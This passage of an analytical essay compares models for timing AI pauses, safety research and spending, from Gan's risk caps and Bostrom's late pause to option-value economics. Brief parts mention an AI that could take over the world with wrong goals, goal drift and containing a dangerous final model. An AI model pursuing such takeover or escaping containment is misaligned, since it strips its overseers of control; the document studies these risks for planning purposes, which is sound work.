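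Gan sets this rule and four others so that each delays development by up to 12 months, then compares the remaining risk. The first column of figures is calculated as if the danger ends when the period does. The second includes the hazard that the final model still poses afterwards, which declines as safety research continues.

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe if danger ends with the period | Probability if danger continues |
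|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| Pause with capability research moved to safety | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Pause with all computing power serving customers | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 64.5% | 22.7% |
| Capability research restricted to older models | 68.2% | 45.2% |

If danger ends with the period, the cap achieves little because it doesn't change the first 13 months and its year of delay comes when the models are already dangerous. The pause with safety research is just as long but comes near the beginning, when standing still adds almost no danger. Delay without extra research is a poor substitute, as the pause that serves only customers shows.

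Gan fitted the rate of learning to the AI Futures Project's estimate of 40 percent for a regime built around capped risk, but simulating a cap of similar size gives 64.5 percent. Either the AI Futures Project was too optimistic about caps, or assessors and companies would act well before the limit, which the simulated lab never does.

The cap looks far better if the final model stays dangerous, because knowledge gained near the end then protects people for a long time. Its result comes within about 3 points of the pause with safety research. Much of the case against late delay therefore depends on the danger ending at month 18. Gan defends that assumption by suggesting that a very capable AI still under control could help align its successors. This is possible, but it assumes that people have already solved the problem that makes the period dangerous.

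A cap can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research is weak. Suppose safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, while full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The lab must then fall 52 months behind to stay under the cap, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 95 percent, because years just below the cap add up to more risk than a few months far above it.

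### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

A government that slows its leading lab also has to worry about rivals. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore adds a second promise, that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. A period that would take 18 months at full speed must then finish within 30 months.

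Whether both promises can hold depends on how productive safety research is. At the fitted productivity, the 57-fold cut in the final model's state hazard takes at least 17.2 months. Less productive research would take proportionally longer. At 0.57 of the fitted productivity, the cut would take the full 30 months, and below that, both promises could not hold under any rule.

That figure is generous, since it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan therefore looks for a workable plan. The lab puts everything into safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the original development path exactly one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development work that would have needed half of the lab's computers needs only an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety.

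This plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because training new models adds step hazard, which doubles the final hazard and requires one more halving. At 0.69, the year of learning contributes 1.96 units of knowledge and the development phase contributes 2.78, for a total of 4.74, which is just enough. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a plan that works nor proves that none exists.

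With productivity at 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the plan's benefit because the 75 percent assumes the fitted productivity, and less productive research would make full speed more dangerous too. At half the fitted productivity, the risk at full speed is 93.5 percent. At the fitted productivity, the plan's risk falls to 2 percent.

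Almost all of this safety comes from the plan rather than from the monthly cap. A lab that stayed at the cap of 0.0492 for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.476, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. A monthly cap therefore guarantees little safety unless something also limits the total hazard.

Under the plan, customers would go without service for all 30 months, which Gan estimates would lose them 13 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. If better evidence let regulators rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the lab could learn for 7.5 months instead of 12 and keep serving customers during development. The five-year loss would then fall to 4.1 percent, but the risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

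The plan fails on Gan's central estimate if half of early knowledge loses its value as models improve, because it would then need a productivity of 1.07, which is higher than the fitted value. How well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next may therefore matter as much as how quickly researchers find them. Researchers can study both before the period begins.

Gan also assumes that the lab obeys. A company under a cap would have reason to label some of its capability research as safety research, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Even honest safety work can make models more capable. In a version of the model where a fifth of the computing power devoted to safety also advances capability, the monthly cap raises the probability of catastrophe to 99 percent, whereas a pause with safety research still cuts it by 49 percentage points.

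### The case for pausing late

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by Nick Bostrom, favours moving quickly until very capable AI exists and then pausing briefly before releasing it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a "safety windfall" once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly under controlled conditions, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors, and can use its abilities to speed up their work. They will solve the easiest problems first, so the windfall will not last.

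In one of Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 10.5 percent, and another year of work would remove only half a percentage point.

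Bostrom's calculation considers only the interests of people alive today, and it counts waiting as a harm because some of them will die of ordinary causes before the benefits arrive. They have on average 40 years left to live, so a year's delay exposes each of them to roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying too soon to benefit. He assumes that success would extend life expectancy to 1,400 years. Launching at once would therefore be better than never launching even at a 97 percent risk of catastrophe, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations would accept far less risk, but Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work.

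Gan and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Gan's month 0 is when AI that fully automates software engineering arrives, which is already late in the technology's history, so neither argues for pausing years before such systems exist. They disagree about the final stretch because two of their assumptions differ. First, Bostrom expects research to become much more productive once the finished system is available, while Gan's main case assumes research productivity stays constant. Second, Bostrom's pause comes before general deployment and adds no new danger in his basic version, while Gan's final models pose a serious hazard every month they exist.

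The second assumption can reverse the answer. At month 17, a month of research in Gan's model would still save 0.057 of cumulative hazard, about half as much as at the start. The pause isn't worth taking only because the existing AI model adds 0.183. If a lab could secure that AI well enough that it posed almost no threat, a very late pause would be worthwhile. Similarly, when Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause to represent a world that near-finished AI has made more dangerous, the best pause in the scenario above shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Waiting until late therefore requires good containment, which the lab needs to have ready before the pause begins.

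Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. One that comes too early might seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause again when it would help. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes. A temporary measure might become permanent. Gan's calculations include none of these risks, and several would count against an early start.

Bostrom also worries that computing power could build up during a pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends. In Gan's model, the buildup lowers the risk. A 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the lab would resume with more computers and spend less time at each dangerous level. The benefit disappears for pauses that begin after month 12.8. It also depends on the assumption that a step in capability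 is equally dangerous however fast the lab takes it. If faster steps are more dangerous because testers have less time with each model, Bostrom could be right.

### When growing richer makes a society safer

In both accounts, safety comes from researchers using the extra time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add another source, a society's willingness to pay. In their model, better technology raises the maximum that people could consume, and a planner decides what share of it they do consume. Giving up the rest makes the world safer. For example, a society might ban a risky production method or pay for a system to detect new epidemics.

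The hazard is proportional to T^α x^β, where T is the level of technology, x is the share that people consume, and β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. If the planner also halves x, people consume as much as before and the hazard falls to half its original level. If a society kept its consumption constant while technology grew steadily, the hazard would shrink exponentially. The total danger over all future time would then be finite, so permanent survival would be possible.

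A planner would not make this sacrifice at first. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and it makes sense to adopt risky technologies as they arrive. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less, and they have a better life to lose. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that gets worse and then better as a country develops. Faster growth brings the safe period forward. Expecting faster growth also makes people more careful today, since they have more to lose.

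On this view, a month of delay does harm that Gan leaves out, because it postpones the wealth that would have paid for protection. This could matter a great deal over a century, but it probably matters much less over eighteen months, since in that time citizens would have to grow richer and their government would have to change its priorities and enforce new rules.

The 75 percent figure is odd because Gan's full-speed lab keeps devoting 5 percent of its computing power to safety even as the monthly hazard rises about 250-fold. A planner of the kind Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe would raise that share long before the end. The full-speed figure is therefore best read as the risk if nobody reacts. A society that responded even moderately well would gain less from a formal pause, because it would already be doing some of the same work.

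It is uncertain whether anyone would react this way. The model has one planner who understands the risk and controls the whole economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can increase danger if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself hazardous, and a race between companies that each gain from moving first could involve both. The falling half of the curve is also only a prediction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted that the dangerous period is temporary, without defending the idea strongly.

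### How impatience shrinks a late danger

Gan counts a catastrophe in month 18 as exactly as bad as one in month 1, but economists usually give less weight to later events. *The Economics of p(doom)* values the future by summing human wellbeing at each moment, multiplied by the probability that humanity is still alive and by a discount factor, e^(−ρt). The rate ρ measures pure impatience, not the risk of extinction, which the probability of survival already covers.

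A catastrophe at time t destroys all the wellbeing that would have come after it. If wellbeing would otherwise stay constant, under the formula this loss is e^(−ρt) times the loss from a catastrophe today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a catastrophe in 50 years counts for 22 percent as much as one now, so a planner using that rate would spend less than a quarter as much to prevent it. If wellbeing grew by 2 percent a year, the later catastrophe would destroy more wellbeing and would count for 61 percent as much as one now.

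Discounting shrinks late-peaking risks more than steady ones. If the doubling hazard from the earlier example is stretched over sixty years, it doubles every ten years, and half of the total falls in the last ten. With a 3 percent discount rate and constant wellbeing, the weighted danger is about 27 percent of the unweighted total. It would be 46 percent if the same total were spread evenly over the sixty years. An impatient planner would therefore neglect the late-peaking risk more, although both carry the same probability of catastrophe.

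Discounting has a negligible effect over Gan's eighteen months, since a catastrophe at the end of the period still counts for 96 percent as much as one at the beginning. It matters far more for gradual disempowerment or Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse, if these take decades. Even so, *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. The loss is so large that, even after discounting, it can justify spending far more on safety than the world does now.

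Impatience can favour delaying a risk. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes at the moment of launch and the reward is spread over centuries, so discounting mostly shrinks the reward. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who does not discount should wait 8 months before launching, while someone who discounts at 3 percent should wait 2.6 years. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, an impatient person wants that better life sooner, and should launch at once at the same 3 percent rate.

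## Which kinds of work to do early and which to leave

In Gan's model, safety research is a single activity that a lab can do more or less of. A planner with spare money or people has more options, such as testing today's models, training researchers, negotiating treaties and saving money for later. Some of this work is more valuable if it starts early, and some is better left until people know more about the danger.

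### Five reasons why timing matters

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord set out five considerations for work on existential risks that would stretch over decades.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and how to tackle it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was greater, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had started later, she could have chosen better. Gan describes a similar loss over eighteen months, in a case where early knowledge loses half its value.

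The other four considerations favour an early start. Course setting means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. If the movement notices this early, it trains fewer people for the wrong job. Self-improvement is like a university degree, which benefits a student for longer if taken at the start of a career. An organisation likewise benefits for longer if it becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, in its first years.

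Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested at a few percent above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people who go on to recruit others can work faster, and Ord thought that one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours of labour. This growth levels off once the people easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

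Serial depth is a reason to start early on work whose stages have to follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If protection against a risk needs a long chain of discoveries, even many researchers hired in the final year may not finish it in time. Ord was least sure of this consideration, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

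He guessed that specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might have ten times the value of the same work done later. A tenfold gain from growth takes a long time. If a movement grows by 10 percent a year, an early addition to it becomes about eleven times as large in 25 years, but only 1.6 times as large in five.

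In 2014, Ord recommended a decade with more emphasis on growth, self-improvement and course setting, followed by more research on specific risks. There seemed to be enough time for this, because the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 in a survey of 174 experts, and 2050 among leading AI researchers. The decade he had in mind is over, so his advice now favours specific research, even for someone who still expects such AI in 2040.

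Ord allowed for some specific research at the start but valued it mainly for its side effects. It could show whether a risk was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, and give donors something concrete to support. Early researchers would therefore do best to choose problems whose answers would change what other people do next.

### Preparing for an early or a late arrival

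Planners often do not know when a late-peaking risk will peak. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that this uncertainty strengthens the case for specific research now. If AI arrives early, only the people already working on its dangers can help, so each of them makes more difference than they would if it arrived late, after many others had had time to work on the problem.

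He compared two problems. The early one, S, is making AI safe if roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 20 years of 2015. The late one, L, is making AI safe if AGI arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on either problem is p, the probability of facing that problem, times the chance that the extra work solves it.

To estimate that chance, Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problems are. A solution might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. In that case, going from 10 to 100 researcher-years adds about as much chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of one more researcher-year is then inversely proportional to the total, r, that the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt multiplied this by n, which measures how relevant present work will turn out to be. His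 direct model is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 favours work on early AI. This version assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes the opposite, that total work on each problem grows exponentially, so anyone who raises it by 1 percent today also leaves it 1 percent higher at the deadline. Under the same assumption about difficulty, that 1 percent adds an equal chance of success whenever the deadline falls. An hour of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total, so what matters is h, the amount of work people have already done:

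v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The inputs came from a few of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They discussed the probabilities, but not the other inputs, before giving their estimates.

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI relative to late AI, p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work to early AI relative to late AI, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
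| Total work on late AI relative to early AI, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work so far on late AI relative to early AI, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an hour spent preparing for early AI is worth about three hours spent preparing for late AI. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was vastly more valuable than the other, and leaned slightly towards more work on early AI.

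Even that conclusion depends on guesses. Using the lowest estimate for every input gives a direct result of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the assumption about difficulty also matters. If the chance of success grew with the square root of total work instead of its logarithm, the tenfold difference in resources would contribute a factor of only about 3.2. The direct result would then be 1.04, almost a tie.

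He also suspected that people would neglect preparing for early AI for reasons unrelated to the value of the work. Suppose someone spends twenty years preparing for an event that has a 1 percent chance of happening. In 99 cases out of 100, the work will look wasted, and in hindsight the event will seem to have been nearly impossible. Few people want to take that risk with their career, even if the preparation is worthwhile.

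### What changes when early AI becomes more likely

The median ratio of 0.22 means that, if AGI arrives within the 70 years, there is an 18 percent chance that it arrives in the first 20. Raising that chance while keeping the other medians gives these results:

| Chance that AI comes early | p(S)/p(L) | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
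| 50% | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | 45 | 9 |

Both models favour preparing for early AI when the figure is above 25 percent, and many forecasters now put it higher. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. He uses the term to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science. He gives an 80 percent chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. If the two periods start in 2026, at least half of his probability falls in the first 20 years and at most 40 percent in the following 50, so the ratio of the first to the second is at least 1.25.

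The other inputs would also change, however. As more people expect AI soon, more of them prepare for it, so early AI becomes less neglected. Suppose early and late AI are equally likely, but total work on late AI is only twice that on early AI, and late AI has so far received half as much work as early AI. The direct model then gives 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the growth model gives 0.5, close to the original results. Other changes favour early AI. Today's models may resemble the dangerous ones more closely, which would make present research more relevant, and a nearer deadline leaves less time for work to accumulate. Nobody has published new estimates of all four inputs together, so a higher probability of early AI is not enough to decide how to divide the work.

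### A spending plan from 2022

Donors face the same choice with money, which earns interest while they wait. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer 2022) models this choice for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In the model, one funder controls all the money that the effective altruism movement had set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over how companies and governments develop AGI, and savings. The funder aims to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, averaged over its possible arrival dates and discounted by 2 percent a year for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

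Cook and Corlouer recommended spending at least 5 percent of the capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated actual spending at 3 percent or less. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 25 percent a year if safety was easy and 35 percent if it was hard. With a median of 2050, it was about 15 percent if safety was easy and roughly 5 to 7 percent if it was hard.

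The reversal comes from an S-shaped link between preparation and success. The first efforts on a hard problem achieve little, and the chance of success rises steeply only after a lot of preparation. A funder with decades to spare can save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is close, there is no time to save, so it makes sense to spend quickly. The benefit of good timing also varied. The best schedule beat steady spending of 4 percent a year by 39 percent when safety was moderately hard and the median AGI date was 2030, but by less than 2 percent when safety was hard and the median was 2050.

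Their figures also conflict with Ord's view of which resources last. He recommended building political influence early because people can redirect it to whatever problem turns out to matter. Cook and Corlouer assumed that influence loses half its strength in 2.8 years, as the favoured companies fall behind and new ones appear, while research loses only about 3 percent of its value a year. At that rate, most influence bought ten years ahead would be gone by the time it was needed. They still had a reason to buy some early, because they expected competition to make influence up to 50 times as expensive as in 2015.

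If funders could recognise that AGI was six months away and spend a tenth of their money in that time, the model's measure of success rose by 36 percent. Being able to do this also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected.

Several of the model's inputs are now out of date. More than half of the movement's estimated $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after publication. Cook and Corlouer expected capital to grow by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent over a decade. They ran the model with median AGI dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, each now four years closer. They also assumed that AI progress did not affect safety research, and they left out most research paid for by others, which they considered the model's biggest weakness. AI companies now do a good deal of safety research.

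Correcting these inputs would push the answer in opposite directions, because a poorer funder should save more while a nearer deadline calls for faster spending. Most of the roughly 40 inputs were also quick guesses, and Cook reported sometimes spending no more than five minutes on one. The recommended percentages are therefore mainly of historical interest, but how the answer changes with the deadline and the difficulty of the problem is still useful.

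### Google DeepMind's rule for deferring a risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, decides which dangers to study now. For most harms, the approach is to release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and then tighten the safeguards. This does not work for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. For example, physicists on the Manhattan Project had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they could not safely test it.

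For severe risks, Shah and colleagues respond to the evidence dilemma with a rule that puts Ord's idea of nearsightedness into practice. They sort these risks by how the necessary capabilities might arise. If they can see how foreseeable improvements to current methods would produce a dangerous capability, they start developing safeguards. If they can't, they defer work on the risk until more evidence is available. By then the worry may have turned out to be unfounded, or researchers may know enough about the capability to design a better safeguard.

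They apply it to several cases. AI that speeds up AI research by doing the same kind of work as human researchers is foreseeable, so they address it now. They defer AI that edits its own internal parameters, the new dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and goal drift, in which a model's goals change because it reasons so powerfully during use. One reason they gave was that models were still poor at learning new skills during use, as measured by the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people and were then hard for AI.

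That evidence has since weakened, because later models score much higher on the original puzzles. Higher scores do not show that a model's goals can drift, but they are a good reason to look again. Deferring work on a risk safely depends on good monitoring, and Shah and colleagues said that developers should keep monitoring this ability so that they notice when the risk becomes plausible.

The rule also assumes that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow. Such gradual progress can still be very fast in calendar time. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a capability that once seemed five years away could arrive in six months, while a safeguard that takes two years to build may still take that long. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI to speed up safety research too, but accept that nobody can predict whether it will keep pace in the longer term.

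They leave out gradual disempowerment for a different reason. They think it needs its own remedies, often new norms or institutions that one developer cannot create, because it arises from the combined behaviour of many people and organisations. A government should not take the omission to mean that the problem can wait.

### What people cannot leave to later AI systems

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that some work can be left to future AI systems if these become much better than people at solving problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for new drugs without it will help only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, although they would like a few people to build expertise in it.

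The main proposed test for early work is whether a problem, or the best chance to deal with it, will come before AI can help. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country before anyone has built a superintelligence that is safe to rely on. A later, wiser system could not easily restore the balance of power, because the group would control that system too.

Some chances to reduce a risk disappear well before the risk peaks. Institutions and treaties can take years to set up, and a politician or chief executive chosen today may still be in office when the crucial decisions are made. Rules made now can also stay in place for decades. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a reason to help shape the next one, but a rule based on a poor forecast could last just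 as long. Early rules are therefore safer if they include a review date.

An agreement may also be possible only while nobody knows who will gain from breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever of them builds it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share. It would also be far stronger than the other side, so much of the early work would be finding a way to enforce the promise.

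People can also prepare to make good use of AI when it arrives. Procurement rules or concerns about secret data may keep officials from using the best systems, and changing those rules takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start now, because progress could later be so fast that a delay of a few months would matter.

They list the gradual handover of social functions to AI as one of the competitive pressures where some chances to act may close early. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose the means to resist as they lose influence. If that is right, limits on the handover need to be in place while governments and employers still depend on people.

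### Spreading work across possible dates

Deciding what has to come first is harder when the deadline could be three years away or thirty. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse to pick a convenient date, and against waiting for it to be resolved, which may not happen until the events are under way. He quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that gives top-level AI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next and 37 percent later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong almost two times in three.

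Ord illustrates the alternative in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Some experts tell a town that a nearby volcano could erupt within a year, while others say ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, or it will have wasted the extra time if the eruption comes late.

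The same reasoning can justify slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five. A new book would then keep about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In the interview he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value to early AI, but it would still be the better choice if it could do ten times as much good as a quick one. New research fields, organisations and senior government careers all take this long to build.

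Ord thinks different people can prepare for different dates, as long as someone covers each plausible period. In his view, people who can achieve something soon should do so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution should take it. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while people already in AI safety may do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results.

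A commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the EA Forum objects that most people should still concentrate on the case where AI comes early, because it is more dangerous, more neglected and easier to plan for. The commenter adds that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Cotton-Barratt's models leave out this last point because they treat the two kinds of work as independent. Another reply disputes that the field is well prepared for AI to come early, arguing that the field puts too much effort into research that may not finish in time and too little into delaying AI.

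A hypothetical example shows how much the point about transfer matters. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if AI comes early and 0.5 if it comes late, while a slow project is worth nothing if AI comes early. The first commenter sees about an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. At those odds the quick project has an expected value of 0.75, so the slow one must be worth more than 1.5 in the late case to beat it. With Ord's one-in-five chance of an early arrival, the slow project needs to be worth only more than 0.75. A slow project that would do ten times as much good as the quick one is the better choice at either estimate, but one worth between 0.75 and 1.5 is better only at Ord's. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of early AI.

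## When it pays to wait for better information

A planner who does not know when a danger will peak, or whether it is real, can also wait to decide until she knows more. Waiting is valuable when new information could change her decision. Economists worked out this value in the 1970s for decisions about whether to develop wild land.

### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) both described it. They considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose future value was unknown. People can still develop a preserved area later, but they cannot restore a developed one. A planner who compares only the average benefits of the two choices overlooks this difference.

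Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. The dam would earn 1 over the next ten years and 10 after that. If preserved, the valley would earn nothing for ten years and then turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds. Building now is worth 11 and never building is worth 9 on average, so if the government had to make a final choice now, it should build. If it waits ten years, it can build if the valley is worthless, which earns 10, and preserve the valley if it is worth 18. The average is 14, so waiting beats building now by 3, even though the government loses the dam's first ten years of income.

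*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares two measures of this benefit. Quasi-option value (from Arrow, Fisher and Henry) is what learning is worth to someone who will wait anyway. In the example, waiting is worth 10 without new information and 14 with it, so the quasi-option value is 4. The option value used in investment theory is the net gain from being able to wait. Building now is worth 11, so that gain is 3. If the dam earned 5 in the first ten years instead of 1, building now would be worth 15. The quasi-option value would still be 4, but the government should build at once because waiting would be worth only 14.

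The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* warns that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. If ten years of study left the odds on the valley even, the government would have given up 1 for nothing.

### Two irreversibilities

In the valley, only the dam is irreversible, so option value favours leaving things as they are. With most risks from a new technology, doing too much and doing too little can both be irreversible mistakes. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this problem for pollutants that build up over time, such as greenhouse gases. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until people know how harmful they are. But a country that replaces its coal plants cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to invest less in the meantime.

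With AI, irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but irreversible spending and rules are a reason to wait. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies, and a government that builds a licensing system around the wrong danger may be stuck with it for decades. A planner can weaken the case for waiting by choosing early measures that are easy to reverse, such as a rule that expires after two years or testing equipment that is useful for several risks.

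In some numerical models of climate policy, sunk investment has a much stronger effect than the persistence of greenhouse gases. That result may not apply to AI, because the spending at stake may be small compared with a permanent loss of control.

### Why expecting to learn does not settle the direction

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that the usual theory could not support the claim that people who expect to learn more about an irreversible harm should be more careful than people who don't. Several economists had made this claim about greenhouse gases.

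That theory relies on a test published in 1980 by the economist Larry Epstein. Better information will leave people surer that the danger is real or surer that it isn't. To apply the test, we work out how much a little more caution today would be worth under each belief people might hold later. If a graph of this value against the belief curves upward, more extreme beliefs raise its average, and people who expect to learn should be more careful now. If it curves downward, they should be less careful. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither condition, so the test can't determine whether people who expect to learn about warming should be more or less careful now.

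The prospect of better information can favor either cutting emissions now or waiting. Suppose a country has emitted 100 units of a lasting pollutant. If bad news would make it want a lifetime total of 120, it can still emit 20 more and then stop, so its past emissions do not constrain it. If bad news would make it want a total of 80, it has already emitted 20 too many and cannot undo them. Irreversibility gives it a reason to have emitted less only in the second case. In both cases, the prospect of learning is also a reason to leave some of the cuts until later, when the country can match them to the actual danger.

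Whether to wait for better information also depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose use may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. With the utility function economists use most, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Many economists assume a higher coefficient, in which case the prospect of better science would justify less prevention now.

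*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the original intuition. It concludes that people who expect to learn more should keep their options open in more cases than economists had recognised, including whenever information is worth more to people with more flexibility. The effect fails if people are very unwilling to consume less at one time to consume more at another. So a planner who expects to know more in five years can't tell from that alone whether to act now or wait, and has to compare the two.

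### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 0.1 probability of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it is. Acting now brings a certain loss of 2 but prevents 80 percent of the larger loss. The expected total loss is then 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4, compared with 10 if nobody ever acts.

The alternative is to wait until people know the truth, and act only if the danger is real. Late action costs 10, but people pay for it only one time in ten. If it averts a share e of the loss, the expected total is

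0.1 × [10 + 100 × (1 − e)] = 11 − 10e

Waiting is better only if late action averts more than 70 percent of the loss (e above 0.7), which brings the total below 4. If late action averts 80 percent, as much as early action does, the total is 3. If it averts only half, the total is 6.

The 70 percent depends on how likely the danger is:

| Probability that the danger is real | Expected total if people act now | Share of the loss that late action must avert for waiting to win |
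|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | More than 10% |
| 5% | 3 | More than 50% |
| 10% | 4 | More than 70% |
| 20% | 6 | More than 80% |
| 50% | 12 | More than 86% |

Disagreement about the probability matters most when the probability is low. Two people who put it at 5 and 10 percent could easily reach opposite conclusions, while two who put it at 20 and 50 percent will usually reach the same one.

The example assumes that people learn the truth with certainty before the harm occurs. Suppose instead that monitoring misses a real danger one time in five. Late action must then avert more than 85 percent of the loss. If monitoring also raises a false alarm in a tenth of cases without danger, and people take late action each time, the requirement rises to 96 percent.

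It also assumes no discounting. The loss and the price of late action both come later, while the price of early action is due now. If people valued later amounts at half, waiting would be better whenever late action averted more than half the loss.

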